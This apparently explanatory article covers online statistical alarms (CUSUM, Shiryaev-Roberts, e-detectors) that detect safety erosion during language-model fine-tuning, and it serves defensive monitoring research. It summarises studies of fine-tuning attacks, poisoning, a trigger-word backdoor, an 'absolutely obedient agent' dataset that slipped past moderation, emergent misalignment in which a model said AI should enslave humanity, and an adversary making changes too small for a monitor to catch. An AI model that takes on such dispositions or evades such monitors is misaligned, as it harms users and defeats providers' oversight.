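# Online Statistical Alarms for Safety Degradation During Fine-Tuning

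## How fine-tuning can damage safety, and what an alarm would watch

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a chosen dataset. The model's developer first trains it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trains it to follow instructions and decline dangerous ones. Fine-tuning adapts the resulting model to a particular use, and a few thousand examples may be enough. A hospital may want a model that writes in the style of its clinical notes, while a bank may want one that sorts complaints. Many customers never handle the model themselves. They upload the examples, and a provider runs the training and hosts the fine-tuned model. According to *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, six large companies including OpenAI, Google and Amazon had by then opened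 or announced such a service.

Fine-tuning can damage the safety behaviour that the developer trained into a model. A statistical alarm is a rule that checks measurements of the model during fine-tuning and signals when they suggest such damage. Its designer also wants to know in advance how often it will give a false alarm.

### What happens during a run

Each training example pairs an input *u* with the answer *a* that the model ought to give. The training program takes a small batch of examples, works out how probable the current model makes each desired answer, and nudges the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output, also known as weights) so as to raise those probabilities. In symbols, it lowers the loss

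L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(aᵢ | uᵢ),

where θ stands for the parameters. One nudge is an update, and one pass through the dataset is an epoch. Now and then the program saves a copy of the model, a checkpoint, which the provider can load and test like any finished model.

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + sBA, where s is a fixed scaling factor, B has r columns, and A has r rows. The number r, called the rank, is much smaller than the dimensions of W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA with r = 16 trains 131,072 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million for full fine-tuning.

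Refusal training works the same way. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 harmful requests from a public collection, each paired with a refusal written by GPT-4o. Afterward, the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers instead of refusing, was 0%. Developers also train models on human preferences between answers. Both methods produce refusal by updating the model's weights, and later updates can disturb it.

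The damage seems to be shallow. Guo and colleagues still found a refusal signal in the middle layers of a model damaged this way, but a stronger compliance signal had overtaken it near the output. Copying the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the lost margin in favour of refusing. After a short damaging run, ten refusal examples were enough to bring the compliance rate back to 0%. These models have seven and eight billion parameters, and larger ones may differ.

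### Three causes of damage

Safety erosion, the loss of safety behaviour during fine-tuning, can result from data chosen to cause it, from harmful examples planted among benign ones, or from entirely benign data.

People can deliberately damage a model's safety by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave an early demonstration in October 2023, on models long since superseded, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of its replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies graded most harmful rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after five updates.

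Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. The model's compliance with 35 harmful requests unrelated to that advice rose from 13% to 38%. A second copy, trained on correct answers to the same questions, complied with 21%, so some of the rise may come from fine-tuning itself. That 8-point increase may also be noise, because Kaplan estimates that differences smaller than 11 to 23 points can't be detected reliably with so few requests.

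Data poisoning means slipping harmful examples into a dataset that has an innocent purpose. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama-2 7B to refuse harmful requests, then used LoRA to fine-tune it to classify 5,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The harmful-compliance rate was 6.2% after fine-tuning on clean data, but 78.3% when a tenth of the 5,000 examples were harmful. Accuracy on the reviews barely changed, from 95.4% with clean data to 94.5% with poisoned data, so a customer who tested only the task would have had no reason for concern.

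Those planted examples made the model comply with harmful requests in general. A backdoor causes bad behaviour only when the input contains a particular trigger. In 2023, Qi and colleagues built one using a mix of 100 harmful examples, each with three extra words in the request, and 100 examples in which the model refuses the request without those words.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can erode safety even when nobody intends harm. In the same early work, one epoch on Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Guo and colleagues have since found much greater damage from much less data. They fine-tuned the standard Llama 3.1 8B on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples and also measured its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%.

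| Llama 3.1 8B, from Guo and colleagues | Harmful-compliance rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

For an alarm, the LoRA rows matter more than the jump to 75.4%. With LoRA, the model keeps nearly all its general knowledge and looks safe after fine-tuning on a small dataset, but after a large one it answers almost half of the harmful requests. The jump to 75.4% comes with a loss of more than 13 points of general knowledge, and at 5,000 examples the fully fine-tuned model scores little better than guessing, which any customer would notice. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also one that Qi and colleagues had described as aggressive in their own Alpaca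 runs.

These percentages can be compared only within a study, because each study used a different criterion for counting replies. Qi and colleagues counted only replies given the worst grade, Guo and colleagues counted any reply that a judge model found unsafe, and Kaplan counted any reply that complied.

### Emergent misalignment

The damage can also extend well beyond weaker refusals. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none, according to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary (2026). When asked for philosophical reflections, it said that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called the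 effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Kaplan notes that the effect was small when the training data presented the same insecure code as serving an educational purpose, so the content of the code was not enough to produce it.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the standard test, which consists of eight open-ended questions far from the training topic. A second model, GPT-4o in the original work, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold prevents gibberish, which a badly damaged model can produce in quantity, from being counted as misaligned.

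At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used 44 prompts from Betley's work and a stricter grader. They produced emergent misalignment by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, and also through reinforcement learning, in which the model is scored on its answers rather than given examples to copy. Malicious data may not be necessary. The position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that after one fine-tuning run on unusual aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) met the criterion for misalignment.

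Such rates depend a good deal on how the tester counts. Those 54 answers would be 4.5% of all 1,200 that the model produced. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 26.8% for a model trained on bad medical advice, but over 168 prompts and with every answer in the denominator. The rate also depends on the questions. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a single fine-tuned model had very different rates across 44 questions, generally highest on those about safety and harm. Tracking the rate through a run therefore requires keeping the questions, the judge and the denominator fixed.

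### Before, during and after

A provider can examine the data before training, the model during training, or the model after training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups attacks and defences into similar phases, and its experiments suggest that a defence built for one phase seldom stops an attack from another.

Screening the data takes few resources and comes first, but it can only find problems that are visible in the examples. In 2023 Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out harmless requests. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of the conversations, yet training on them for ten epochs raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 87.3%. Ordinary data gives a screen even less to detect.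 Guo and colleagues used an earlier group's method to pick the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. Full fine-tuning on these still produced a compliance rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

Testing the finished model catches damage of any origin if the test brings it out, but a test without the trigger will miss a backdoor. Kaplan found a subtler problem in a model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful. On questions about seeking resources and influence for itself, the model looked no worse than a copy trained only on correct advice when it reasoned before answering, but with reasoning switched off, it gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often. By the time the finished model is tested, the customer has also paid for the whole run, and a single bad result does not show when the damage occurred.

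Checks during the run have the same weaknesses as the tests they use, but they let the provider stop before the damage is complete. With the obedient-agent data, GPT-3.5 Turbo stood at 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. The provider can also return to the last checkpoint that tested safe and keep the useful training up to that point. The checks also show roughly when the damage happened. If one checkpoint passes and the next fails, the examples used between them are the first to inspect. This works best in the first epoch, before examples repeat, and hardly at all when an attacker has spread the bad examples evenly.

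An alarm can help only if the run is long enough to interrupt. Based on the published settings, Alssum and colleagues' runs on film reviews took 3,000 updates, which leaves room for many checks. The 100-example runs with full fine-tuning took 25. Qi and colleagues' five updates on Llama-2 would be over before the first check in most monitoring schedules, and the only safe checkpoint might be the original model.

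### A run as a stream of numbers

An alarm monitors a fine-tuning run as a sequence of numbers Z₁, Z₂, Z₃, …, with one for each checkpoint or update. The monitored statistic Z might be a harmful-compliance rate, a misalignment rate, or some quantity from inside the model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) used two judges to score a model's replies to harmful prompts after every epoch of training on Alpaca, one for harmful content and the other for compliance. The compliance scores were generally higher, because a reply can go along with a request and still contain nothing harmful. The same run therefore produces two different sequences, and the provider has to choose between them before setting a threshold.

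Test results also vary by chance, even when the model has not changed. Suppose a provider tests each checkpoint on 300 harmful requests, and the starting model answers 6% of them. If each request independently has that chance of being answered, an unchanged model answers 18 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. Successive counts of 15, 21, 17 and 23 would be unremarkable. Counts of 22, 25, 24 and 27 are harder to dismiss, even though no single count is alarming, and a good alarm rule should be able to combine such evidence across checkpoints.

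Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that monitoring a language model is a problem of exactly this type, which statisticians call online change-point detection. The scores follow one distribution up to an unknown time κ, the change-point, and another afterwards. The alarm is the time

τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : W_t(Z₁, …, Z_t) > b},

that is, the first check at which a summary W of everything observed so far exceeds a threshold b. Statisticians call τ a stopping time, because the decision to stop at check t uses only what is known by check t. An alarm before κ is false; after κ, the difference τ − κ is the detection delay. A higher b makes false alarms rarer and the delay longer.

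Xie's article is a short discussion piece without experiments. It concerns deployed models, whose behaviour may shift as users, prompts and software versions change, but some of the argument applies easily to fine-tuning. A provider in charge of a fine-tuning run is better placed than someone watching live traffic, since it can put the same questions to every checkpoint and reload an earlier one. Xie also warns that successive scores may depend on one another, which is true of checkpoints because each shares most of its parameters with the one before.

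Xie sets the threshold by reference to a normal regime, which for a deployed system can simply be its behavior last month. A model being fine-tuned has no such stable period to serve as a baseline. It changes at every update, as the customer intends, and its parameters drift even in harmless runs, so an alarm for any kind of change would sound in every run.

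## False alarms, detection delay and the CUSUM rule

Every fine-tuning run changes the model, so the provider has to decide how much loss of safety it will accept and then watch for more. Suppose it decides that a harmful-compliance rate of 5% is tolerable and 15% is harmful. It saves 40 checkpoints during the run and tests each on 50 harmful prompts, 2,000 in all. It draws the prompts at random from one large collection without repeats, which keeps the mix of questions steady and makes each answer a separate piece of evidence. The rate may jump from 5% to 15% at some point, and the alarm should sound soon afterwards. The figures in this hypothetical example are calculated, not measured.

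### Testing every checkpoint at the 5% level

An obvious method is to run an ordinary significance test at each checkpoint and sound the alarm at the first failure. If the tests work at the 5% level, a model that has not changed fails one in 20 of them. Over 40 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

With only 50 prompts, the provider can't set the false-alarm rate at exactly 5% per checkpoint. The closest it can get without exceeding 5% is to raise the alarm when the model complies with six or more prompts. If the true compliance rate is 5%, this happens at 3.8% of checkpoints, and 79% of safe runs still have at least one false alarm.

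Dependence between the tests changes these figures but does not remove the problem. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) shows that if each test is run at level α, the chance of a false alarm within the first m tests is at most mα, however the tests depend on one another. At α = 5%, this bound reaches 100% by the twentieth test, so it is no use for a run of 40. Dividing the 5% equally among the 40 checkpoints, so that each test is run at 0.125%, keeps the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the run to at most 5%.

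In the example, the stricter rule raises an alarm when at least nine of the 50 answers at a single checkpoint comply. It works reasonably well for a jump to 15%, which it detects after about three checkpoints on average, but it takes about 17 to detect a rise to 10%. The rule uses only the latest checkpoint, so several checkpoints in a row with seven or eight complying answers each don't raise an alarm.

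Factory inspectors faced the same problem a century ago. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) trace the rule of judging each observation on its own to Walter Shewhart's work on industrial quality control, and note that it can be very slow to detect small changes. In 1954, Page proposed accumulating evidence across observations instead. To judge whether this is an improvement, the provider needs to measure both false alarms and detection delay.

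### Measuring false alarms and delay

Xₜ is 1 if the model complies with the t-th prompt the provider uses and 0 if it refuses. The change-point κ is now the first prompt to which the higher compliance rate applies, and the stopping time τ is the prompt at which the alarm sounds. P_∞ and E_∞ denote probabilities and averages in a run where the change never comes, and E_κ denotes averages when it comes at κ.

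Two measures of false alarms matter here. The average run length, or ARL, is the expected time to the first alarm when no change ever happens:

ARL = E_∞[τ].

The per-run false-alarm probability is the chance that an alarm sounds at any time in a safe run of m prompts:

P_∞(τ ≤ m).

Delay is harder to sum up in one number, because it depends on when the change comes and on what the alarm had recorded before it. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, set up the problem in terms of the worst case for both:

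D_L(τ) = sup_κ ess sup E_κ[(τ − κ + 1)⁺ | X₁, …, X_{κ−1}].

The essential supremum (ess sup) picks out the least favourable answers that could have come before the change, and the outer supremum picks out the least favourable change-point. The superscript plus replaces negative values with zero, and the added 1 counts the prompt at κ itself. A less pessimistic measure comes from Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*. It keeps the worst change-point but averages over the earlier answers, given that no false alarm has already sounded:

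D_P(τ) = sup_κ E_κ[τ − κ | τ ≥ κ].

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and delay with a simulation. After about 500 observations of random noise, the mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, a shift too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, Page's rule detected the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would already have given a false alarm at observation 112.

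### How CUSUM adds up evidence

Page's rule, called CUSUM for "cumulative sum", starts by asking how much more probable an answer is at the harmful rate than at the tolerable one. Compliance is three times as probable (0.15/0.05), while a refusal is slightly less probable (0.85/0.95, or about 0.89). Logarithms turn the product of many such ratios into a sum. Write f₀ for the distribution of an answer before the change and f₁ for its distribution afterwards. Prompt t then contributes the log-likelihood ratio

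ℓₜ = log[f₁(Xₜ)/f₀(Xₜ)],

which is +1.099 for compliance and −0.111 for a refusal. It takes almost ten refusals to cancel one harmful answer.

If the provider knew that a change, if any, had come at prompt k, it could simply add up the contributions from k onwards. Earlier answers are equally probable under both accounts, so they cancel. As it doesn't know k, CUSUM uses whichever starting point makes the case for a change strongest:

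Wₜ = max(0, max_{1≤k≤t} (ℓ_k + … + ℓₜ)).

The provider need not store the old answers to compute this. The best starting point for prompt t is either the one that was best before, or, if the total from there has fallen below zero, a fresh start. Hence

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), with W₀ = 0,

and the alarm sounds when Wₜ reaches a threshold b.

The tutorial *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) also describes the rule in terms of drift. The plain running sum of the ℓₜ here tends to fall by about 0.051 per prompt before the change and rise by about 0.070 per prompt after it. CUSUM measures how far the sum has climbed above its lowest point so far. Without the reset at zero, a long safe stretch would build up a large negative total that evidence of harm would have to cancel before an alarm could sound.

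The provider can also update W once per checkpoint. A checkpoint with c complying answers out of 50 contributes 1.210c − 5.561, which is negative when c is four or fewer and positive otherwise. The table covers seven checkpoints with a threshold of log 10,000 (about 9.2), and its last column shows a related rule.

| Checkpoint | Complying answers out of 50 | Contribution | CUSUM, W | Shiryaev-Roberts, R |
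|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2 | −3.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 6 | +1.7 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 8 | +4.1 | 5.8 | 438 |
| 6 | 4 | −0.7 | 5.1 | 213 |
| 7 | 9 | +5.3 | 10.4 | about 44,000 |

CUSUM raises the alarm at checkpoint 7. The ordinary count at checkpoint 6 delays it only slightly, since it does not outweigh the two high counts before it. The last reset, after checkpoint 3, also gives an estimate of when the damage began.

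The Shiryaev-Roberts rule adds the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points instead of keeping only the largest. It also has a simple recursion,

Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) exp(ℓₜ), with R₀ = 0,

and gives an alarm when R reaches a threshold B. In the table, with B = 10,000, it stops at the same checkpoint as CUSUM. The two rules usually behave much alike. Halme and Koivunen simulated a shift of half a standard deviation, with every rule set to an ARL of 1,000. CUSUM had the shorter delay when the change came at the very start, which was the worst case for both, and Shiryaev-Roberts was faster when the change came later.

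This second rule also shows why a threshold controls the ARL. As long as nothing has changed, each likelihood ratio exp(ℓₜ) has an average of exactly 1. The recursion therefore adds 1 to the expected value of R at every step, and after t steps that expected value is t. By the optional stopping theorem, the same balance holds at the alarm: the average of R when the alarm sounds equals the average time to the alarm. R is then at least B, so the ARL is at least B too. The exponential of a positive W is the largest single term in the sum that makes up R. CUSUM with threshold b therefore can't sound before Shiryaev-Roberts with threshold eᵇ, and

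ARL ≥ eᵇ.

Setting b = log 10,000 guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000 prompts. The guarantee still holds if the provider updates W only once per checkpoint, because this leaves fewer starting points to choose from and can only delay an alarm.

### How long detection takes

The upward drift after the change has a name, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of f₁ from f₀. It is the average log-likelihood ratio when the data come from f₁:

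D(f₁‖f₀) = Σₓ f₁(x) log[f₁(x)/f₀(x)].

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For a change from 5% to 15%,

D = 0.15 log(0.15/0.05) + 0.85 log(0.85/0.95) ≈ 0.070 nats a prompt.

Lorden proved that, as the required ARL grows, the shortest possible worst-case delay approaches

delay ≈ log(ARL) / D(f₁‖f₀),

and that CUSUM achieves it. The formula is a height divided by a speed. To keep false alarms as rare as one in 10,000 prompts, the threshold need be no higher than log 10,000, and once the change has come, W climbs towards it at an average of D per prompt.

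No rule can do much better, as a rough argument shows. Suppose a rule usually detects the change within d prompts. The answers that trigger the alarm are then typically about exp(dD) times more probable under the harmful rate than under the tolerable one. An unchanged model must therefore produce such answers by chance about once in exp(dD) attempts, and each prompt starts a new attempt. An ARL of γ requires exp(dD) to be about γ or more, so d must be at least about (log γ)/D.

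In the example, an ARL of 10,000 prompts gives a delay of 9.21/0.0702, or about 131 prompts. This is just over two and a half checkpoints, so the alarm would typically sound at the third checkpoint after the damage. The nine-answer rule has an ARL of about 66,000 prompts and would need 17 checkpoints to detect a rise to 10%. A CUSUM designed for that rise, with the same ARL, would need about 11.

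Smaller changes take far longer to detect. If the rate rises only from 5% to 7%, the divergence is about 0.0038 nats per prompt and the formula gives about 2,450 prompts, more than the run contains. The rise is a fifth as large as before but takes almost 19 times as long to detect, because for small changes the divergence shrinks with the square of the change. An attacker can exploit this. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) analyse an attacker who knows the required ARL and makes the change correspondingly small.

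Lorden's result applies in the limit of very rare false alarms. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed that restriction. He proved that, for any required ARL γ, CUSUM with a threshold that makes its ARL exactly γ has the smallest worst-case delay, in Lorden's sense, of all stopping times with E_∞[τ] ≥ γ. On Pollak's measure, the corresponding results favour variants of Shiryaev-Roberts, though only in the limit, and the first-order delay is the same log(ARL)/D.

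The worst case is also easy to find for CUSUM. W starts at zero and never falls below it, and a positive W when the change comes shortens the expected delay. *Quickest Change Detection* explains that the expected delay is therefore longest when the change comes at the first observation. A provider can estimate this delay by simulating runs that are harmful from the start, without trying every possible change-point and history.

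Moustakides's theorem requires independent observations and exact knowledge of both distributions. In the example, random sampling of fresh prompts makes independence plausible as long as the rate stays constant within each period. Exact knowledge of the harmful rate is less plausible, since nobody knows in advance how badly a dataset will damage a model. If the true rate is higher than assumed, the CUSUM still works well. One designed for 15% would detect a jump to 40% in about 25 prompts, half a checkpoint. A rate lower than assumed is a bigger problem, because W drifts upwards only if the true rate exceeds 9.2%. At 8%, W keeps falling back to zero, and any alarm is largely due to chance.

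The provider should therefore design the rule for the smallest rise it cares about, and accept that it will detect large rises more slowly than a rule designed for them would. E-detectors, a more recent family of alarms, can work without assuming one specific harmful rate.

### What an ARL means in a short run

An ARL of 10,000 prompts sounds ample for a run of 2,000, but an average can hide a great many early alarms. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, proved that for CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution when the threshold is high. In a safe run, W keeps returning to zero. Each excursion away from zero is a nearly independent attempt to reach the threshold, with a small chance of success, so the alarm is about as likely in one stretch of the run as in any other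 of the same length. It follows that

P_∞(τ ≤ m) ≈ 1 − exp(−m/ARL).

With m = 2,000 and an ARL of 10,000, the chance of a false alarm during a safe run is 18%. A provider that hosts 1,000 safe runs would interrupt about 180 of them. To lower the chance to 1%, it needs an ARL of about 200,000 prompts, a hundred times the length of the run.

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the ARL. Multiplying the ARL by 20 adds log 20, or about 3.0, to the required height, which W takes 43 more prompts to reach. Lorden's formula therefore gives a delay of 174 prompts instead of 131. False alarms fall from 180 to about 10 in 1,000 runs, and the added delay is less than one checkpoint. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) finds a similar tradeoff for a different detection rule. Its bound on the delay grows with log γ if the user fixes an ARL of γ, and with log(Δ/α) if the user fixes a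 false-alarm probability of α, where Δ is the time of the change.

The exponential approximation held up well in simulations by Pollak and Tartakovsky, who ran each rule 100,000 times at each of several thresholds on data with no change. For CUSUM, the fit was already very good at an ARL of about 120. The guarantee ARL ≥ eᵇ was conservative in these simulations. With eᵇ = 41, the simulated ARL was 397, almost ten times the guaranteed minimum.

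The gap is even wider in the running example, where the true ARL is roughly 30 times eᵇ by Pollak and Tartakovsky's approximation. A threshold of log 10,000 would therefore give an ARL of about 300,000 rather than 10,000. A provider that set the threshold by simulation could choose a lower one and detect the damage sooner. The table compares Lorden's formula with a finer calculation that uses the lower threshold and accounts for W resetting at zero and overshooting the threshold.

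| ARL in prompts | False-alarm chance over 2,000 prompts | Delay for a rise to 15%: Lorden's formula | Finer calculation | Delay for a rise to 7%: Lorden's formula | Finer calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18% | 131 | about 75 | 2,450 | about 700 |
| 200,000 | 1% | 174 | about 120 | 3,240 | about 1,500 |

The formula overestimates the delay in every case, and by a wide margin for the faint change. It more reliably predicts the extra delay from a stricter false-alarm standard, which for a rise to 15% is a little over 40 prompts on either calculation. In Halme and Koivunen's simulations, too, the worst-case delay rose linearly with log(ARL), at the slope the formula predicts. The rise to 7% is still hard to detect. At a 1% false-alarm chance, the alarm would take about three-quarters of the run on average, so it would usually miss a change that began after the first quarter.

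Pollak and Tartakovsky conclude that the ARL fully captures the false-alarm risk of these rules. That is reasonable when the exponential approximation holds, but an ARL by itself gives very little information about a short run. For example, a rule that raises an alarm at the first prompt half of the time and otherwise waits until prompt 20,000 has an ARL of about 10,000, yet it stops half of all safe runs immediately. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) describes a stricter standard that excludes such rules. It limits the chance of a false alarm within any m successive observations, which for a suitable m also implies a lower bound on the ARL.

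*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) compares three ways to control false alarms. A designer can require a minimum ARL, limit the chance of a false alarm up to a fixed horizon, or limit that chance over an endless stream. A rule that meets the endless-stream limit also meets the other two, since a rule that may never sound an alarm has an infinite ARL. The horizon of a fine-tuning run is known before the first update, so the chance of a false alarm per run is the natural standard. Customers can also understand it as the chance that the provider will stop a harmless job.

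All these calculations assume that a safe run stays at the tolerable rate. False alarms can be more common than calculated when that assumption is wrong. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applied a sequential alarm to patients' blood tests after a heart attack. At an ARL of 180 measurements, the exponential formula gave a 28% chance of a false alarm within the first 60, but the alarm sounded for 39% of the patients who survived. At an ARL of about 1,203, the formula gave 5%, but the actual figure was 23%. The survivors' potassium levels had changed too, though apparently by less than those of the patients who died. A provider that treats every harmless fine-tuning run as unchanged should likewise expect more false alarms than the formula gives.

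## Alarms that do not need a model of the harm

To use CUSUM, a provider must know how the model answers before and after the change, which in the running example meant compliance rates of 5% and 15%. A real provider knows neither rate exactly. A safe model might comply 2% of the time at one checkpoint and 4% at the next, and a bad dataset might push the rate to 8% or to 40%. But the provider can set a limit on the compliance rate, here 5%, based on how much harm it will tolerate. A newer family of alarms, which treats evidence as gambling winnings, needs only that limit to guarantee a low rate of false alarms.

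### Betting against safety

Suppose the provider starts with an imaginary $1 and bets, prompt by prompt, against the hypothesis that the model's compliance rate is at most 5%. It fixes each bet's payoffs before the model answers. No payoff may be negative, and if the hypothesis is true, a $1 stake must return at most $1 on average. The return on a $1 stake is an e-value, which is any non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the hypothesis. A large e-value means the hypothesis is false or the provider was lucky. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces this way of testing to work by Ville in 1939.

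A suitable bet for the running example uses the same ratios as CUSUM. A harmful answer multiplies the provider's wealth by 0.15/0.05 = 3, and a refusal multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. If the true compliance rate is p, the expected multiplier is

3p + 0.895(1 − p) = 0.895 + 2.105p.

This is exactly 1 at 5% and smaller at any lower rate, for example 0.937 at 2%. The provider doesn't need to know p. The rate can vary from prompt to prompt or depend on earlier answers, as long as the chance of compliance, given everything seen so far, never exceeds 5%.

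The 15% now affects only how well the bet pays, so a wrong guess cannot cause extra false alarms. Some bets are still much better than others. A bet that pays 20 for a harmful answer and nothing for a refusal is also fair at 5%, but the first refusal would leave the provider with no money, and so unable to register later harm. Ramdas and colleagues recommend choosing the bet whose multiplier has the largest expected logarithm, because each bet multiplies the reinvested wealth. If the rate really is 15%, that bet is the likelihood ratio, with its multipliers of 3 and 0.895. Log-wealth then grows on average by 0.070 per prompt, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that determined CUSUM's delay.

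The same bet also works for graded scores. Its multiplier is 1 + λ(X − 0.05), with λ ≈ 2.105, where X is 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal. X can also be a judge's harmfulness grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The expected multiplier is at most 1 whenever the average grade is at most 0.05, however the grades are distributed, whereas CUSUM would require the whole distribution of grades.

If the provider reinvests everything at each prompt, its wealth Eₜ is the product of all the multipliers so far. This product is an e-process, meaning that

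E[E_τ] ≤ 1 for every stopping time τ

whenever the hypothesis is true. A gambler can't beat a fair or unfavourable game by choosing when to leave. Ville's inequality follows:

P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α at some time t) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the provider stops when its wealth first reaches 1/α, or at prompt m if that comes sooner. Its average wealth when it stops is at most 1. Runs that reach the threshold end with wealth of at least 1/α, and the others end with at least zero, so the share of runs that reach it is at most α. This bound holds for every m, so it holds for a run of any length.

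A provider that raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 100 will therefore stop at most 1% of safe runs, however often it checks. It also loses nothing by restricting itself to bets. Ramdas (2026) explains in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that any alarm with a per-run false-alarm probability of at most α is equivalent to an e-process that stays at zero until the alarm and equals 1/α afterwards.

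### Why a single bet reacts too slowly

A bet that starts at the beginning of the run is a poor change detector. Suppose the model complies 2% of the time for the first 20 checkpoints, well within the limit. Log-wealth changes on average by

0.02 × 1.099 − 0.98 × 0.111 ≈ −0.087

per prompt, so after 1,000 prompts it has fallen by about 87. The original dollar is now worth about 10⁻³⁸ dollars.

The compliance rate then jumps to 15%, and log-wealth starts rising by 0.070 per prompt. For wealth to reach 100, log-wealth must recover the 87 it lost and rise another 4.6. This takes about 1,300 prompts, but the run has only 1,000 left. A new bet placed at the jump would need about 66 prompts. The old bet takes longer to detect that the model has become harmful if the model was safer at first.

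### Restarting the bet

CUSUM avoids this problem by resetting at zero. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, generalise the idea by starting a new e-process at every possible change time. In gambling terms, the provider stakes a fresh $1 before each prompt and lets all the earlier bets continue. If Λₜ⁽ʲ⁾ is the value at prompt t of the bet that began at prompt j, the total is

Mₜ = Λₜ⁽¹⁾ + Λₜ⁽²⁾ + … + Λₜ⁽ᵗ⁾.

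This total is an e-detector, which Shin and colleagues define as a non-negative process M, computed from the observations so far, that satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ and every distribution the hypothesis allows. The proof is a matter of accounting. By prompt τ the provider has staked τ dollars. It decides whether to place the j-th dollar using only the answers before prompt j, and from then on the expected return on that dollar is at most $1. Adding up the returns gives the inequality.

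The guarantee on the average run length, or ARL, takes one more line. Let T be the first time that M reaches a threshold A. Then M_T is at least A, so

A ≤ E[M_T] ≤ E[T] = ARL.

With the multipliers 3 and 0.895, the sum Mₜ is the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic. The e-detector proof extends that statistic's guarantee from a steady 5% to every pattern of rates within the limit. Taking the largest of the bets instead of their sum gives a version of CUSUM, which is also an e-detector. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the provider can't simulate a threshold, because with the same A its alarm never sounds later and has the same guarantee. The guarantee is fairly tight in the example. No answer can multiply wealth by more than 3, so M is less than 3(A + 1) when the alarm sounds, and the ARL at a steady 5% is between A and about 3A. For CUSUM, the true ARL was about 30 times the guaranteed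 one.

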